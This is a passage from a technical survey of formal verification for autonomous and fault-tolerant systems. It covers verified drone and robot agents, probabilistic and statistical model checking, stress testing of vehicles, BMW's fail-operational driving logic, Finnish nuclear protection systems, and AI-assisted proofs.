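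Webster and colleagues then compared this environment with a realistic flight simulator. With the sensor at full range, the two aircraft came within 1,129 feet of each other in the checked model but within 820 feet in the simulator. The model had let the aircraft change heading instantly. After they gave the model a realistic rate of turn, its distance fell to 929 feet, and the rule still held.

A more detailed environment can cause a check to miss some of the agent's behaviour. When the environment only sends "intruder" or "no intruder", the checker tries both and covers every reaction the agent can have. If it instead calculates positions, the intruder may never come close enough to trigger the sensor, and the checker never examines the agent's response. Webster and colleagues suggest using several environments with different amounts of detail.

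### A small agent that can stop a robot

The group later also used a checked agent to supervise software that is too complicated to check. *Safe-ROS* (Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis, 2025) does this on a wheeled robot for inspecting nuclear sites. Unverified software steers the robot, and a Gwendolen agent runs alongside it. The agent has one plan. When it believes that an obstacle is too close, meaning within five centimetres, it sends a stop command and adds the belief "stopped".

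AJPF proved that whenever the agent believes it is too close, it eventually believes it has stopped. The requirement was for the robot to stop immediately, but AJPF cannot express explicit times. The result also shows little about the robot's motion, because the agent's plan adds the belief "stopped" after sending the stop command, whether or not the wheels have stopped.

Benjumea and colleagues therefore separately checked the small program that sits between the steering software and the motors. This program replaces every speed command with zero when the agent has requested a stop. They rewrote its logic in Dafny, a programming language with built-in proof tools, and proved that the logic does this. In laboratory tests with moving obstacles, the robot stopped each time it detected something too close.

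Benjumea and colleagues left sensor data processing and the robot's communication software out of the proofs. In this prototype, the agent and the steering software share one laser scanner and one computer, so a single failure could disable both the robot's steering and its supervisor. The design specifies separate hardware for a final version. They also warn that stopping doesn't always make the robot safe, for instance if it stops near a hazard.

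### When the beliefs are false

Suppose the drone's navigation unit fails without reporting it and keeps sending a plausible but wrong position. The agent never believes that navigation has failed, so it never has to land. It satisfies the belief-based requirement and may fly into a hillside. A check of the whole drone would find this failure by reaching a state in which navigation has failed and the drone is still in Fly, as long as the model separates the unit's actual condition from what it reports.

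Fisher and colleagues accept that an agent can pass verification and still cause an accident. They separate the question of whether the agent chooses correctly given its beliefs from the question of how accurate those beliefs are. Their method checks only the first. For the second, engineers need separate guarantees that the sensors report correctly and that the control software carries out what the agent decides.

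The cruise-control study shows how the two kinds of guarantee can be combined. Loos and colleagues had already used a theorem prover to show that cars in their model never collide if they follow certain rules, one of which allows a car to accelerate only when the distance ahead is safe according to a formula. Dennis and colleagues wrote an agent that also tries to drive at the speed limit, and used AJPF to prove, in about seven minutes, that the agent accelerates only when it believes the distance is safe. The first proof covers the physics and the second the agent's decisions, but combining them still assumes that the car measures and calculates the distance correctly.

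That assumption is hard to prove when a neural network interprets the sensor data. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) calculates the weakest assumption about the network's outputs that keeps the rest of the system safe. It considers it infeasible to formally check that the network meets this assumption, because the network is too complex and its sensor and surroundings are too difficult to model. It instead proposes monitoring the outputs during operation. *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* (2018) describes similar monitors that show when an earlier proof no longer applies.

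So the reply to the objection is sound in principle, but for many modern machines nobody can yet supply the second guarantee. Checking the agent is still worthwhile, because the errors in the satellite's plans and the aircraft's fuel records would have been dangerous even with perfect sensors. But checking the agent can't replace a check for failures that give it false information.

Dennis and colleagues expect that engineers will often be unable to guarantee correct sensor data, but will know how often a sensor is right. For example, they would like to show that if the sensors are right in 98% of cases and the agent's actions work in 98% of cases, then in 97% of cases the agent never comes to believe it is in a bad state. AJPF cannot calculate with probabilities, so they have begun to connect it to PRISM, a model checker that can.

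## The case for weighing failures by their likelihood

An ordinary model checker treats a double failure that happens once a century the same as one that happens every day. In *Adaptive Stress Testing*, Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) observe that in many fields some route to failure almost always exists. Their example is an oncoming car that swerves into another car's lane at the last moment. Designers therefore need to know how likely each route is.

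Aviation bodies already compare designs this way. A collision avoidance system tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. Its main safety measure is the probability of a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft pass within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. In one set of about six million simulated encounters, this probability was 2.2 in 10,000 with the older system, TCAS, and 1.7 in 10,000 with the newer ACAS X. The standards body RTCA accepted ACAS X as the replacement in 2018. A yes-or-no check could not have distinguished the two systems, because near-collisions are possible with both.

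### Probabilities and open choices in one model

Probabilistic model checking works on models whose steps have probabilities. In a Markov chain, the simplest such model, each state has a fixed probability of leading to each possible next state. The survey *Probabilistic Model Checking* (2025) describes how later tools added costs to also calculate quantities such as power consumption.

In a Markov decision process, each state offers one or more actions, and each action has its own probabilities for the next state. A rule that picks an action in every situation turns the model into a Markov chain, which has a single probability of reaching danger. That probability depends on the rule, so the checker computes the highest and the lowest. In the notation of *Adaptive Human-Robot Collaborative Missions using Hybrid Task Planning* (2025), the query for the highest is P max=? [F danger], where F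 means "eventually".

Let hₙ(s) be the highest probability of reaching danger from state s within n steps. It is 1 if s is already dangerous. For every other state, h₀(s) = 0 and

hₙ₊₁(s) = the largest value, over the available actions a, of Σ P(s′ | s, a) × hₙ(s′)

The sum runs over all possible next states s′. For each action, the checker averages the danger of the next states, then keeps the largest average, or the smallest when finding the lowest probability. Because the calculation covers every reachable state, its result is exact for the model apart from numerical error, but state explosion also limits it.

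The meaning of a result depends on who makes the choices that the model leaves open. *Formal Specification and Analysis of Autonomous Systems under Partial Compliance* (Morse, Araiza-Illan and colleagues, 2016) models a household robot that looks after a person with memory loss. The person wanders at random, while the robot's moves are left open. The model checker PRISM picks the moves that make success most likely, then reports the starting situation in which those moves are least likely to succeed. This shows what the best possible controller could achieve, which may be much more than a particular program achieves. When engineers check for failures, the environment usually makes the open choices, and the engineers want to know the highest probability of danger.

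### The drone's chance of a breach

The drone with the faulty controller breaches its requirement if its link fails and its navigation fails in a later step. Suppose that each fails with probability 0.00001 per step, independently of the other, and that a flight lasts 1,000 steps. The probability of the dangerous order follows in four steps:

1. The link survives the flight with probability 0.99999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.99005, so it fails with probability 0.00995. The same is true of navigation.
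2. Both fail with probability 0.00995 × 0.00995, or about 0.000099.
3. Both fail in the same step with probability of about 1,000 × 0.00001², or 0.0000001, which is small enough to ignore.
4. The two orders are equally likely, so the link fails first with probability of about 0.000049, or 4.9 in 100,000.

That is about one breach in every 20,000 flights. An operator with ten flights a day would expect a breach every five or six years, while a delivery company with 10,000 flights a day would expect one every two days. Both use the same software, and an ordinary checker would give the same verdict for both. An engineer who worked from the minimal cut set {link, navigation} would stop at the second step and get twice the true figure, because the set doesn't include the order of the failures.

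If nobody knows how often the link fails, perhaps because someone may jam it, the modeller can let it fail at any step, or never, without assigning a probability, and keep the probability for navigation. The probability of a breach then ranges from zero, if the link never fails, to just under 1 in 100, if the link fails in the first step and leaves navigation the rest of the flight to fail.

A common cause of both failures can change the result far more than a small error in either rate can. Suppose a drop in voltage cuts off the radio and, a few steps later, the navigation unit. If this has a probability of one in a million per step, a tenth of the rate of either separate failure, it causes a breach in about one flight in 1,000, which is 20 times the risk from independent failures. Even a common cause 200 times rarer than either separate failure would double the risk. But if the voltage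 drop disabled both units in the same step, the drone would land and the requirement would hold. The engineer therefore has to know the order of the failures as well as the rate of the voltage drop.

### Estimating from sampled runs

Statistical model checking replaces the exact calculation with an estimate. The tool generates runs at random, using the probabilities in the model, and counts how many meet the requirement. A standard bound gives the number of runs needed:

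n ≥ ln(2/α) / (2δ²)

With that many runs, the probability that the estimate is off by more than δ is at most α. *Quantitative Risk Assessment in the Design of Resilient Systems* (Mediouni, Dragomir and colleagues, 2018) uses α = 0.005 and δ = 0.05, which requires 1,199 runs. The number of runs does not depend on the size of the model, so the method suits models too large for an exhaustive search.

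Sampling can easily miss rare events, though. A sample of 1,199 drone flights would contain no breach about 94% of the time. By the same formula, an estimate accurate to within one in 100,000 would take about 30 billion flights. Importance sampling reduces this number by making rare failures more common in the sample and then correcting the result for the change.

Mediouni and colleagues used the method to decide which failures of a robot deserve a recovery mechanism. Each mechanism adds components and can slow the system down, so they wanted to add only those that the requirements call for. The robot was Bridget, a test vehicle for planetary exploration. An operator steers it with a joystick, which sends a command every 100 milliseconds. They modelled three failures:

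- the joystick's software stops sending for short periods, more and more often;
- someone unplugs the joystick for a while;
- the program that forwards the commands loses some of them.

With any one of these, the estimated probability that commands kept arriving on time was zero. The rover would have kept carrying out the last command it received. The team therefore had a watchdog program send a stop command whenever no command arrived for 110 milliseconds. After that, the drive software received either a command or a stop on time in every sampled run.

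A rover that keeps stopping is safe but not very useful, so they also estimated how many stop commands the watchdog would send in ten seconds:

| Failure | Most stop commands | Most in a row |
|---|---|---|
| Joystick software stops sending | 88 | 88 |
| Joystick software stops sending, with a reset | 61 | 5 |
| Joystick unplugged | 88 | 35 |
| Commands lost | 88 | 30 |

Only the first failure could keep the rover stationary for the whole ten seconds, so it has its own recovery mechanism, in which the watchdog resets the joystick software after five stop commands in a row. This cut the total number of stops by 31%. But engineers who assess failures one at a time would miss that a reset no longer guaranteed the next command would arrive when commands were also being lost, because the joystick might not be the cause.

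The study gives more information about the harm each failure does than about how often it happens. The model drew the timing of failures from uniform distributions that the team had not measured on the rover, and most of the estimated probabilities were 0 or 1. Mediouni and colleagues say that choosing suitable distributions requires deep knowledge of the system.

### Failure rates for a whole satellite

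Satellite designers have failure rates and need to use them, because reliability requirements usually set a minimum probability that the satellite still works after a given time. The European Space Agency commissioned the COMPASS tools, which combine a model of the design with models of how its parts fail. In a small example, a battery fails on average once every 1,000 time units, and each attempt to reset it works with probability one fifth.

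Bozzano, Cimatti and colleagues, in *Spacecraft Early Design Validation using Formal Methods*, report two studies of one satellite that was then in development. The satellite had to survive any single failure. When it detects a failure, it switches off all other failure monitoring until it has dealt with that one. A checker that allows a second failure during this time could well find a dangerous run. The designers could argue that a second failure is very unlikely in so short a time, but they would need failure rates to support that argument.

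The first study covered the preliminary design. The model had 86 components, 20 failure models and 48,421,100 states before any failures. The failure rates came from the project's table of failures and their effects, which gives the expected number of failures per billion hours. The team tried to calculate the satellite's reliability when a sensor may fail, but the tool ran out of memory after nine hours, while merging equivalent states to produce a Markov chain.

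They had more success with a fault tree for the satellite's switch to safe mode, in which it stops normal operation and waits for help from the ground. COMPASS generated the tree within two hours, and it matched a 66-node tree that engineers had drawn by hand. Calculating its probability took a fraction of a second. The result is less precise because the tree records only which failures combine and, in some places, their order. Bozzano and colleagues describe this simplification as conservative, so it should overstate the danger, as the cut set does for the drone.

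The second study took a year and covered a later, more detailed design. Its model had 246 components and 173 failure models, but careful modelling reduced the states without failures to 2,341. Adding one permanent failure in the solar array raised the number to about 403 million, and a transient failure there raised it to about 136 billion. The team used the model mainly to check whether operators could diagnose failures. An exact reliability calculation would have had to start from those states, so the fault tree was the practical way to get a probability for a satellite of this size.

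### Searching for the likeliest route to danger

Engineers sometimes want to see the most plausible accident before they know the total risk. Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues (2026), in *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems*, separate three tasks: finding any failure, finding the most likely one, and estimating the overall probability of failure. Adaptive stress testing, which Lee and colleagues developed for aircraft, is an early method for finding the most likely failure.

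It uses a learning program to choose the disturbances in a simulator, such as gusts of wind or the moves of other vehicles. After each step, the program receives a score equal to the logarithm of that disturbance's probability. A run that ends in failure earns a bonus, and any other run loses points according to how far it was from failure. Adding logarithms is the same as multiplying probabilities, so the failing run with the highest score is the most likely one. The program doesn't need access to the inner workings of the system under test.

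Lee and colleagues applied the method to prototypes of ACAS X, with the pilots' manoeuvres as the disturbances. They started from 100 encounters between two aircraft and found a near mid-air collision in 18. In several of these, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds a pilot takes to respond to the first warning, and the lower one then began to climb. In the other 82 encounters, a near mid-air collision may be impossible, or the search may have missed it.

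The most likely route can also be a poor guide to the total risk. In the drone's most likely dangerous history, the link fails in the first step and navigation fails in the second. That history has a probability of about one in ten billion, but there are nearly 500,000 dangerous histories with almost the same probability, and together they add up to the total of 4.9 in 100,000.

Later methods therefore look for a range of likely failures. *Robust Planning for Autonomous Vehicles with Diffusion-Based Failure Samplers* (2025) trains generative models to produce collisions and evaluates the models partly by how much of the full variety of failures they cover. It then uses the models to build a driving planner that avoids such collisions.

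Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, tested both approaches on the planner of a commercial driverless truck. In the test scenario, another vehicle cuts in front of the truck while perception errors shift that vehicle's apparent position. In 2,000 runs with random errors, the truck never crashed. With adaptive stress testing, it crashed in 94.6% of 300 runs, though the crashes tended to follow a single pattern. A generative method produced only nine crashes in 300 runs, but they were more varied and much more likely to occur. In four of the nine, the truck could not have braked hard enough to avoid the crash.

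None of these percentages is a crash rate for the road, because the search is designed to find crashes. The same caution applies to the collision figure that Sitorus and colleagues reported for ships. Their program steered two other vessels towards a ship with automatic collision avoidance and caused a collision in 68 of 100 traffic situations. It scored smooth courses as more plausible than abrupt turns, but did not use measured probabilities of how ships behave. All three vehicle studies concern outside disturbances or perception errors, so they show how to rank accidents by plausibility but provide little evidence about subsystems that break down.

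### When the rates are guesses

Supporters of worst-case checking reply that a calculated probability is only as accurate as the failure rates used to calculate it. Engineers can measure how often common relays fail by watching thousands of them, but they have little data on a new part. To show by observation alone, with 95% confidence, that a part fails at most once in a billion hours, they would need about three billion hours of operation without a failure, equivalent to running about 34,000 identical parts for ten years.

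Failure rates are even harder to estimate for software, because it does not wear out. An error is present in every copy from the start and takes effect whenever the right conditions arise, so its failure rate depends on how often those conditions occur. A year of testing never produced the timing that stopped NASA's Remote Agent in flight, so a rate estimated for that error from those tests would have been close to zero.

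Some methods avoid this problem by taking the rates as given. *Resilient Motion Planning for Free-Flying Space Robots under Actuator Failures* (de Maddalena, Verhagen and Tumova, 2026) describes a planner for a robot whose thrusters may fail. In one example, the robot moves out from behind an obstacle early, so that it can coast to its goal even if every thruster stops. The planner maximises the probability of arrival, so which failures the route guards against depends partly on their relative likelihood. If the assumed rates are wrong, the route may guard against a less likely failure instead of a more likely one.

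Because real sensor noise is expensive to characterise, Warner and colleagues assumed errors as large as a safety specification might allow. A sensor that meets the specification should do no worse. But the crash they found most likely is only the most likely under the assumed noise, and a different crash might be more common with a real sensor.

The objection to assuming that failures are independent is stronger, because the assumption tends to be wrong when two things break together. The voltage drop on the drone was one example. Another is two computers running the same program, which make the same mistake when they receive the same input. A checker that simply allows both failures doesn't need this assumption.

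But worst-case checking also relies on judgements of likelihood. An engineer who leaves a failure out of the model, or limits the number of failures, treats everything excluded as impossible. If the engineer assigns probabilities instead, others can at least see the judgement as a number and dispute it.

One model can also combine the two views. Volk, Heck and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm*, show how the checker Storm handles Markov decision processes in which each probability is a range. If the drone's two failure rates lie anywhere between one in a million and one in 10,000 per step, the probability of a breach lies between roughly 5 in 10 million and 5 in 1,000. Because a breach takes two failures, a hundredfold uncertainty about the rates becomes a ten-thousandfold uncertainty about the result. That range is too wide to certify the drone, but its designers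 don't need to narrow it, since correcting one row of the control table removes the breach whatever the rates are. They would need more precise estimates of the rates if the only remedy were a second navigation unit, which would add cost and weight.

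## Whether the search can stay exhaustive at full size

Checking a whole machine against every failure is worthwhile only if the search can finish. Engineers who prefer to check only the decision-making software doubt that it can, and some evidence so far supports them. Pecheur thought NASA's Remote Agent was too large to check as a whole, and the COMPASS tool ran out of memory while checking a satellite.

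A BMW project is a good test of these doubts because the system was complicated, safety-critical and already in road trials. Two papers describe it. Fritzsch, Schmid and Wagner (2020) explain in *Experiences from Large-Scale Model Checking* how they got the checker to handle the model. Schmid, Schraufstetter and colleagues (2020) focus on the safety requirements and the results in *Formal Verification of a Fail-Operational Automotive Driving System*. The two papers count the failures differently, so their figures can't be combined.

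### A car with two ways to drive

The system drives the car while the driver looks away, and asks the driver to take over when necessary. If something breaks, it can't switch itself off, because nobody is ready to steer. It has to keep driving until the driver takes over, or slow the car down by itself.

The car has two channels, each able to drive it. The nominal channel has sensors, one computer that plans the driving, another that controls the vehicle, and the main brakes, steering and engine. The fall-back channel has its own sensors, brakes and steering, and a single computer for both planning and control. It has no engine because losing engine power is safe.

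A part of the software called the arbitration logic decides which channel drives. It can choose among four operating modes:

- **nominal:** the nominal channel drives and everything works;
- **fall-back 1:** the nominal channel drives after a failure in the fall-back channel;
- **fall-back 2:** the fall-back channel's computer drives, using the main brakes and steering;
- **fall-back 3:** the fall-back channel drives alone.

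Seven small state machines run on control units around the car, and their combined states determine its mode. Each machine reads the states of others over the car's data buses before setting its own to initial, ready, active or passive. After a failure, the car has 200 milliseconds to reach a working fall-back mode.

Messages can also go missing briefly when nothing is broken. When a unit stops receiving messages from another, it therefore keeps using the sender's last known state for three cycles of 10 milliseconds before treating the silence as a failure. During those 30 milliseconds, different parts of the car may act on different information. The engineers wanted to know whether any pattern of failures could lead to the wrong mode because of such a gap.

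### Which failures, and when

Fritzsch and colleagues started with 39 basic failures: 10 of control units and power supplies, 3 of whole buses, and 26 of individual communication paths. Some combinations needed their own variables, which brought the number of variables to 42.

BMW's requirements gave the correct mode after every single failure and every pair. In an example from Schmid and colleagues, losing the main steering should lead to fall-back 3, and losing the fall-back channel's power should lead to fall-back 1. If both happen, neither channel can drive and the system should become inactive. But the requirements did not fully specify how two failures could overlap in time, so the team agreed on four rules:

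1. Each failure occurs only once in a run.
2. It can start at any moment and last for any length of time.
3. The order of two failures matters, because the correct mode may depend on it.
4. The second failure may start before or after the first one ends.

A control program then inserted each single failure and each ordered pair of failures into a template of the model, added the requirements for that case, and started the model checker NuSMV, which covered the times at which the failures could happen. This took 42 + 42 × 42 = 1,806 runs, including 42 that paired a failure with itself.

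Each run covers a great many failure histories. If each failure in a pair could occupy any unbroken stretch within 55 steps, it would have 1,540 possible stretches. That would give about 2.4 million combinations for the pair and about two billion for all 861 pairs of different failures. The team confined failures to a limited period after start-up, so the real number depends on that period, but testers could hardly try every case one by one.

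### What the search took and what it found

The team first tried a full symbolic search with decision diagrams. For some pairs of failures, the search ran out of memory, and for others it ran for hours until the team stopped it. NuSMV's option to leave out variables that can't affect a requirement made no difference.

One change to the model did help. Several requirements referred to the past, for example by forbidding two particular modes from both occurring during the same drive. Fritzsch and colleagues replaced these references with flags that record whether a mode has been active, much like the drone's breach flag, and NuSMV then checked the affected requirements quickly.

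The breakthrough came when they switched to bounded model checking, with a limit of 70 steps. Each requirement now took less than 15 minutes, and usually between three and ten. NuSMV can use only one processor core, so they ran 40 copies side by side. The two papers report these totals:

| | Fritzsch and colleagues | Schmid and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Single failures | 42 | 48 |
| Double failures, counting each order separately | 1,764 | 2,256 |
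| Computer | 40 cores, 256 GB of memory | 4 cores, 8 GB of memory |
| Time | about 30 hours for all 1,806 runs | seven days for the double failures |

Both times are short for a safety analysis. Schmid and colleagues note that engineers in the car industry usually work through the effects of each failure by hand, which often takes months and can't cover the possible sequences.

Schmid and colleagues found one error. With particular timing during the recovery of a communication bus, the logic activated two operating modes at once. If the modes belonged to different channels, both channels might have tried to control the car. The researchers call the failure theoretical and see the lack of other errors as a sign that the design was mature. But the system was already driving on roads, and they believe other analyses would have overlooked such errors. One error is a modest result, though it is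 the kind supporters of exhaustive checking predict, since it depends on timing that nobody had thought to test.

The error also shows why the model must allow failures to end. It occurs while a bus is recovering, so a model with only permanent failures could not have produced this run. Schmid and colleagues write at one point that failures "do not disappear", which is hard to reconcile with this error, but the rules in the other paper allow a failure to end.

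### Is 0.7 seconds enough?

At 10 milliseconds a step, 70 steps cover 0.7 seconds of driving. Fritzsch and colleagues thought this was enough because the system takes 15 steps to start up and then stays the same until something fails. A failure causes a change of mode, which has to finish within a set time, and then the system is stable again. If failures occur only within a limited period after start-up, extending the run beyond a certain point shows nothing new.

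The 200-millisecond limit on a mode change equals 20 steps. Start-up and two complete, consecutive mode changes would therefore take 55 steps, leaving 15 to spare.

This argument makes sense because the arbitration logic should be in the same state after an hour of driving without a failure as it is when the car has just started. Checking a failure in the first half-second therefore also covers the same failure an hour later. But the argument only works if the logic contains no slow timers. For example, after a failure the car asks the driver to take over, and brakes if the driver doesn't respond within a set time, presumably several seconds. If a second failure near the end of that wait caused an error, a 70-step search that begins when the car starts would miss it.

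Computing a bound that is certain to be high enough is hard, so Fritzsch and colleagues chose theirs by reasoning about the system. They concede that this bound "may cause the results to be unsound", but are confident that much higher bounds, or an estimate of the necessary one, would deal with the problem. A higher bound would make a missed error less likely but not impossible. They don't report trying induction, which could rule out missed errors.

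### Triple failures, repeated failures and separate clocks

The team stopped at two failures because ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems, treats combinations of three or more as safe unless the safety concept for the particular system requires otherwise. With 48 failures there are 103,776 ordered triples, 46 times the number of ordered pairs. Checking them on the four-core computer would take about 322 days, even if a triple took no longer than a pair. The two-failure limit still allows for several computers going down together, because a power supply failure that takes them all down counts as one failure.

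The rule that each failure occurs only once is harder to defend. A loose connector can fail and recover many times in a minute, and one requirement is that the car must not keep switching between modes. With two failures that each occur once, the checker can test this requirement against only two interruptions. The one error found occurred during a recovery, so runs with several recoveries seem worth checking.

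The model also simplifies time by moving all seven state machines together every 10 milliseconds, whereas the real control units take their steps at different moments. Fritzsch and colleagues tried an old NuSMV feature that moves one module at a time, but it produced many spurious counterexamples. It let a module stand still for any length of time while the others carried on, which the real units don't do.

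Schmid and colleagues would have preferred to let each module lag by a single step, but they postponed this because it would have added a variable for every module and multiplied the time for each run. They argue that failures of any timing and length approximate separate clocks. This is partly true, since a brief communication failure works like a late message. But it delays messages only where something has failed, while separate clocks can shift the timing of every message in the car.

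### Nuclear protection systems with one failure

Finnish researchers Pakonen and Buzhinsky (2019) instead allowed only one failure, which in some cases let them keep the full symbolic search. In *Verification of fault tolerant safety I&C systems using model checking*, they modelled an instrumentation and control (I&C) system that protects a nuclear reactor. They based it on a design proposed for the United States and invented some of the details.

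The system has four identical divisions in separate buildings. In each division, one computer compares sensor readings with their limits, and a second collects the results from all four divisions and votes on whether to act. Finnish rules require such a system to tolerate any single failure, which can include a ventilation fault that disables a whole division.

Because the divisions are identical, the researchers could simplify the model a great deal:

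1. They kept only one of the four voting computers, and assumed that it worked. Whatever holds for it holds for any other working one.
2. They let one of the other divisions fail. It doesn't matter which, since the voter treats them all alike.
3. They let each signal from the failed division take any value at any step, with or without a warning that it was faulty.

The third step allows some strange behaviour, such as a computer with some outputs stuck on and others stuck off. Pakonen and Buzhinsky point out that a cooling failure could cause this.

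They then compared a full symbolic search with a bounded search of 20 steps. The model had 7.3 × 10³¹ reachable states before they added any failures or delays. These are the times for the requirements that both methods could check:

| Model | Full symbolic search | Bounded search |
|---|---|---|
| No failure, no delays | 3 seconds | 98 seconds |
| One failed division, no delays | 38 seconds | 7 hours |
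| No failure, messages may be late | unfinished after 8 hours | 117 seconds |
| One failed division, messages may be late | unfinished after 8 hours | 138 seconds |

The failed division made the full search about 13 times slower, but it was still quick. Late messages kept it from finishing, even when nothing had failed. The BMW team also had trouble with timing, so the number of possible failures may be a smaller obstacle to an exhaustive search than the number of ways separate computers can get out of sync. The bounded search wasn't always faster than the full search, and it took seven hours in the second row.

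In a larger study, *Model-Checking Detailed Fault-Tolerant Nuclear Power Plant Safety Functions* (2019), Buzhinsky and Pakonen modeled the protection system together with two others. They also used the checker to test the assumption that divisions are interchangeable. They ran two copies of a unit side by side, swapped the inputs of one, and confirmed that the outputs always matched. BMW's engineers couldn't have relied on this assumption in the same way, because the car's two channels differ and the order of failures matters.

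With delays included, the bounded search still took under ten minutes for each requirement it could express. The longest counterexample had 14 steps, within the bound of 20, and the two methods agreed whenever both finished. These results are evidence, though not proof, that 20 steps are enough. The BMW papers give no such evidence for their bound of 70. The bounded search could not handle questions such as whether it always remains possible for an output to change, and many of those remained unanswered for the model with delays even after an hour.

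With no failure, the system in the study shuts down the reactor only if readings are too high in at least two divisions. With one failed division, a high reading in one working division may be enough, because the failed division can supply the second vote. The checker confirmed that the failed division can't cause a shutdown by itself.

The researchers chose by hand which division should fail. Buzhinsky and Pakonen (2020) later automated this choice in *Symmetry Breaking in Model Checking of Fault-Tolerant Nuclear Instrumentation and Control Systems*, so that the checker has fewer combinations of failures to examine. They tried the method on three safety functions spread across four systems.

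### State counts and difficulty

The number of states is a poor guide to whether a search will finish. In *Model checking reveals design issues leading to spurious actuation*, Pakonen, Buzhinsky and Björkman (2021) added one hardware failure to each of 13 models from real nuclear projects and ran a full symbolic search on all of them. One model had 3.12 × 10⁵⁹ reachable states, and the search took less than two seconds. Another had only 1.75 × 10²⁰ before they added the failure, and some of its checks took 75 seconds.

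Most of the 13 models took less than five seconds to check with the failure added. This is the best evidence that a full search is feasible for industrial control logic when a failure can occur at any moment. However, each model covered a single system without message delays, and the experiment revealed no new design errors.

Without modelling hardware failures, the same group found 57 design issues in projects for the Finnish nuclear industry, mostly in designs that had already been through conventional checks. A third of the issues depended on the exact timing of outside events. About one in seven arose only when several systems interacted, so checking one system at a time would have missed them.

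Timing became an even greater problem when time ran continuously instead of in steps. *Timed model checking of fault-tolerant nuclear I&C systems* (Buzhinsky and Pakonen, 2020) let computers act at any instant and included requirements with deadlines in milliseconds. The study allowed an hour for each of 28 requirements with deadlines. The proof algorithm IC3 settled one when nothing had failed, and none with a failed division.

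The bounded search found violations of 22 of the 28 requirements with a failed division, typically in about two seconds. It couldn't settle the other six, because it can show that a requirement fails but not that it holds. An engineer with a correct design would therefore have waited an hour without getting an answer.

### A drone among unknown obstacles

A solver can search over unknown surroundings in much the same way as over unknown failures. Ul Ain, Kole and colleagues, in *Finding a Needle in a Haystack*, checked a drone that follows fixed rules. It heads for its destination one grid cell at a time, climbs when an obstacle is in the way, and steps sideways around no-fly zones. They used the solver Z3 to search for any arrangement of obstacles and zones, within stated ranges, that would make the drone break a safety rule or fail to land at its destination within a set number of steps.

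The positions and sizes of obstacles and no-fly zones are unknowns in the formula, so one query covers many possible environments. One set of ranges allows 25,947 versions of a single obstacle and 8,649 of a single no-fly zone. A query with four of each could cover up to about 2.5 × 10³³ arrangements. On the largest grid, with 125 cells along each side, the slowest query that finished took 16 seconds.

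The results are less impressive than these numbers. Ul Ain and colleagues used one set of ranges that kept obstacles away from the drone's usual route and another that put them on or near it. The solver found no violations with the first set, though a few queries timed out. On the three largest grids, it found a violation in every query with the second set. In one of the "safe" examples, the obstacles and zones all lay beyond row 38 of the grid and the drone never went past row 28, so it was clear from the map that they wouldn't meet.

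The drone's parts never fail in this model, and its surroundings don't change during a flight. Once the solver has chosen an arrangement, the fixed rules leave only one possible flight. Failures that can begin at any step would add choices throughout the flight, as they did in the BMW model. The times reported for this drone don't show how much those choices would slow the search. The answer also covers only the chosen number of steps, 30 in the "safe" example.

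### Search and machine-written proof

A proof can cover runs of any length and any number of failures, so it could remove the limits that BMW had to accept. Engineers have mostly avoided such proofs because they take so much work. Helwer (2026), who wrote a guide to building model checkers for TLA+, describes the usual choice as one between a complete proof and model checking, which gives perhaps 80% of the confidence for about a fifth of the effort.

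In August 2026, Helwer argued that this calculation may no longer hold, because AI had become much better at proving theorems over the summer. Proofs about systems rarely need deep mathematics, but they have many tedious steps, which suits a machine. Engineers can now pay a company for a decent chance of getting an automatically generated proof. They may not be able to understand it, but Helwer doesn't think this matters much if they trust the program that checks it. Such programs can have errors too, and he links to a report from the same month about an error that could have let a false proof through.

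Helwer uses "finite-state model checking" to mean visiting states one at a time, which he calls technically obsolete since symbolic methods arrived in the 1990s. That criticism doesn't apply to BMW and the Finnish group, which used symbolic and solver-based methods. But both had to fall back on bounded searches, so his point about proofs still applies to them.

To prove by induction that the car never has two modes active at once, an AI would have to find the right additional facts about the seven state machines and show that they hold no matter which subsystems have failed. The proof would cover three failures as well as two, and an hour of driving as well as 0.7 seconds. Its length would depend on how many kinds of step it has to treat separately.

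No such proof could exist for the logic that BMW checked, however, because the requirement was false. When a prover fails, engineers don't know whether the theorem is false or just difficult. A bounded search gives them the sequence of events that violates the requirement, often within seconds in the Finnish studies. An AI could look for such a sequence too, but running a solver first takes little compute. During design, when requirements often fail, finding these sequences matters more than proving the requirements that hold.

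Helwer says finite-state checkers can also generate tests for the real program and check whether the model allows a recorded run of it. He warns that both uses are very laborious, because hardly anyone designs systems with such tests in mind. He expects the field to split between formal proofs and deterministic simulation testing, in which engineers control the real program so tightly that they can repeat any run exactly. This is one practitioner's forecast from experience with software specifications, not from measurements, and he doesn't discuss machines whose parts break.

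Older checkers are already used on AI-written models. SIGOPS's *Can LLMs model real world systems in TLA+* describes SysMoBench, a benchmark in which a language model receives the source code of one of eleven real systems and writes a TLA+ model of it. The model checker TLC runs each TLA+ model, and further tests compare the model with recorded runs of the code and check whether it meets its main requirements. A proof about an AI-written model would need the same comparison with recorded runs, because even a correct proof doesn't establish anything about the real system if the model is wrong.

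## Whether a passed check holds for the real machine

A finished search or a correct proof establishes what can happen in a model. The result also holds for the real machine under one simple condition, which is hard to verify.

### The inclusion condition

To compare a machine with its model, an engineer needs a rule that translates each real situation into a state of the model. For the drone, the rule might count the navigation unit as "working" while the position it reports is within ten metres of the drone's true position, and as "failed" otherwise. The rule must also translate every dangerous situation into a state that breaks the safety property. A passed check then holds for the real machine if every run of the machine, once translated, is also a run of the model.

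If the condition is met, any safety property that holds in the model also holds for the machine:

1. Suppose the machine could end up in a dangerous situation.
2. Some real run would lead there, and its translation would be a run of the model.
3. That run would end in a state that breaks the property.
4. The checker has established that no run of the model does this, so the machine can't end up in the dangerous situation.

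Nobody can compare all the machine's runs with the model's, but it is enough to compare their starting states and single steps. If every real starting situation translates into a starting state of the model, and every real step into a step the model permits, then every real run, however long, translates into a run of the model. In *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) state a version of this condition for machines that see with cameras, and call a model that meets it a sound abstraction.

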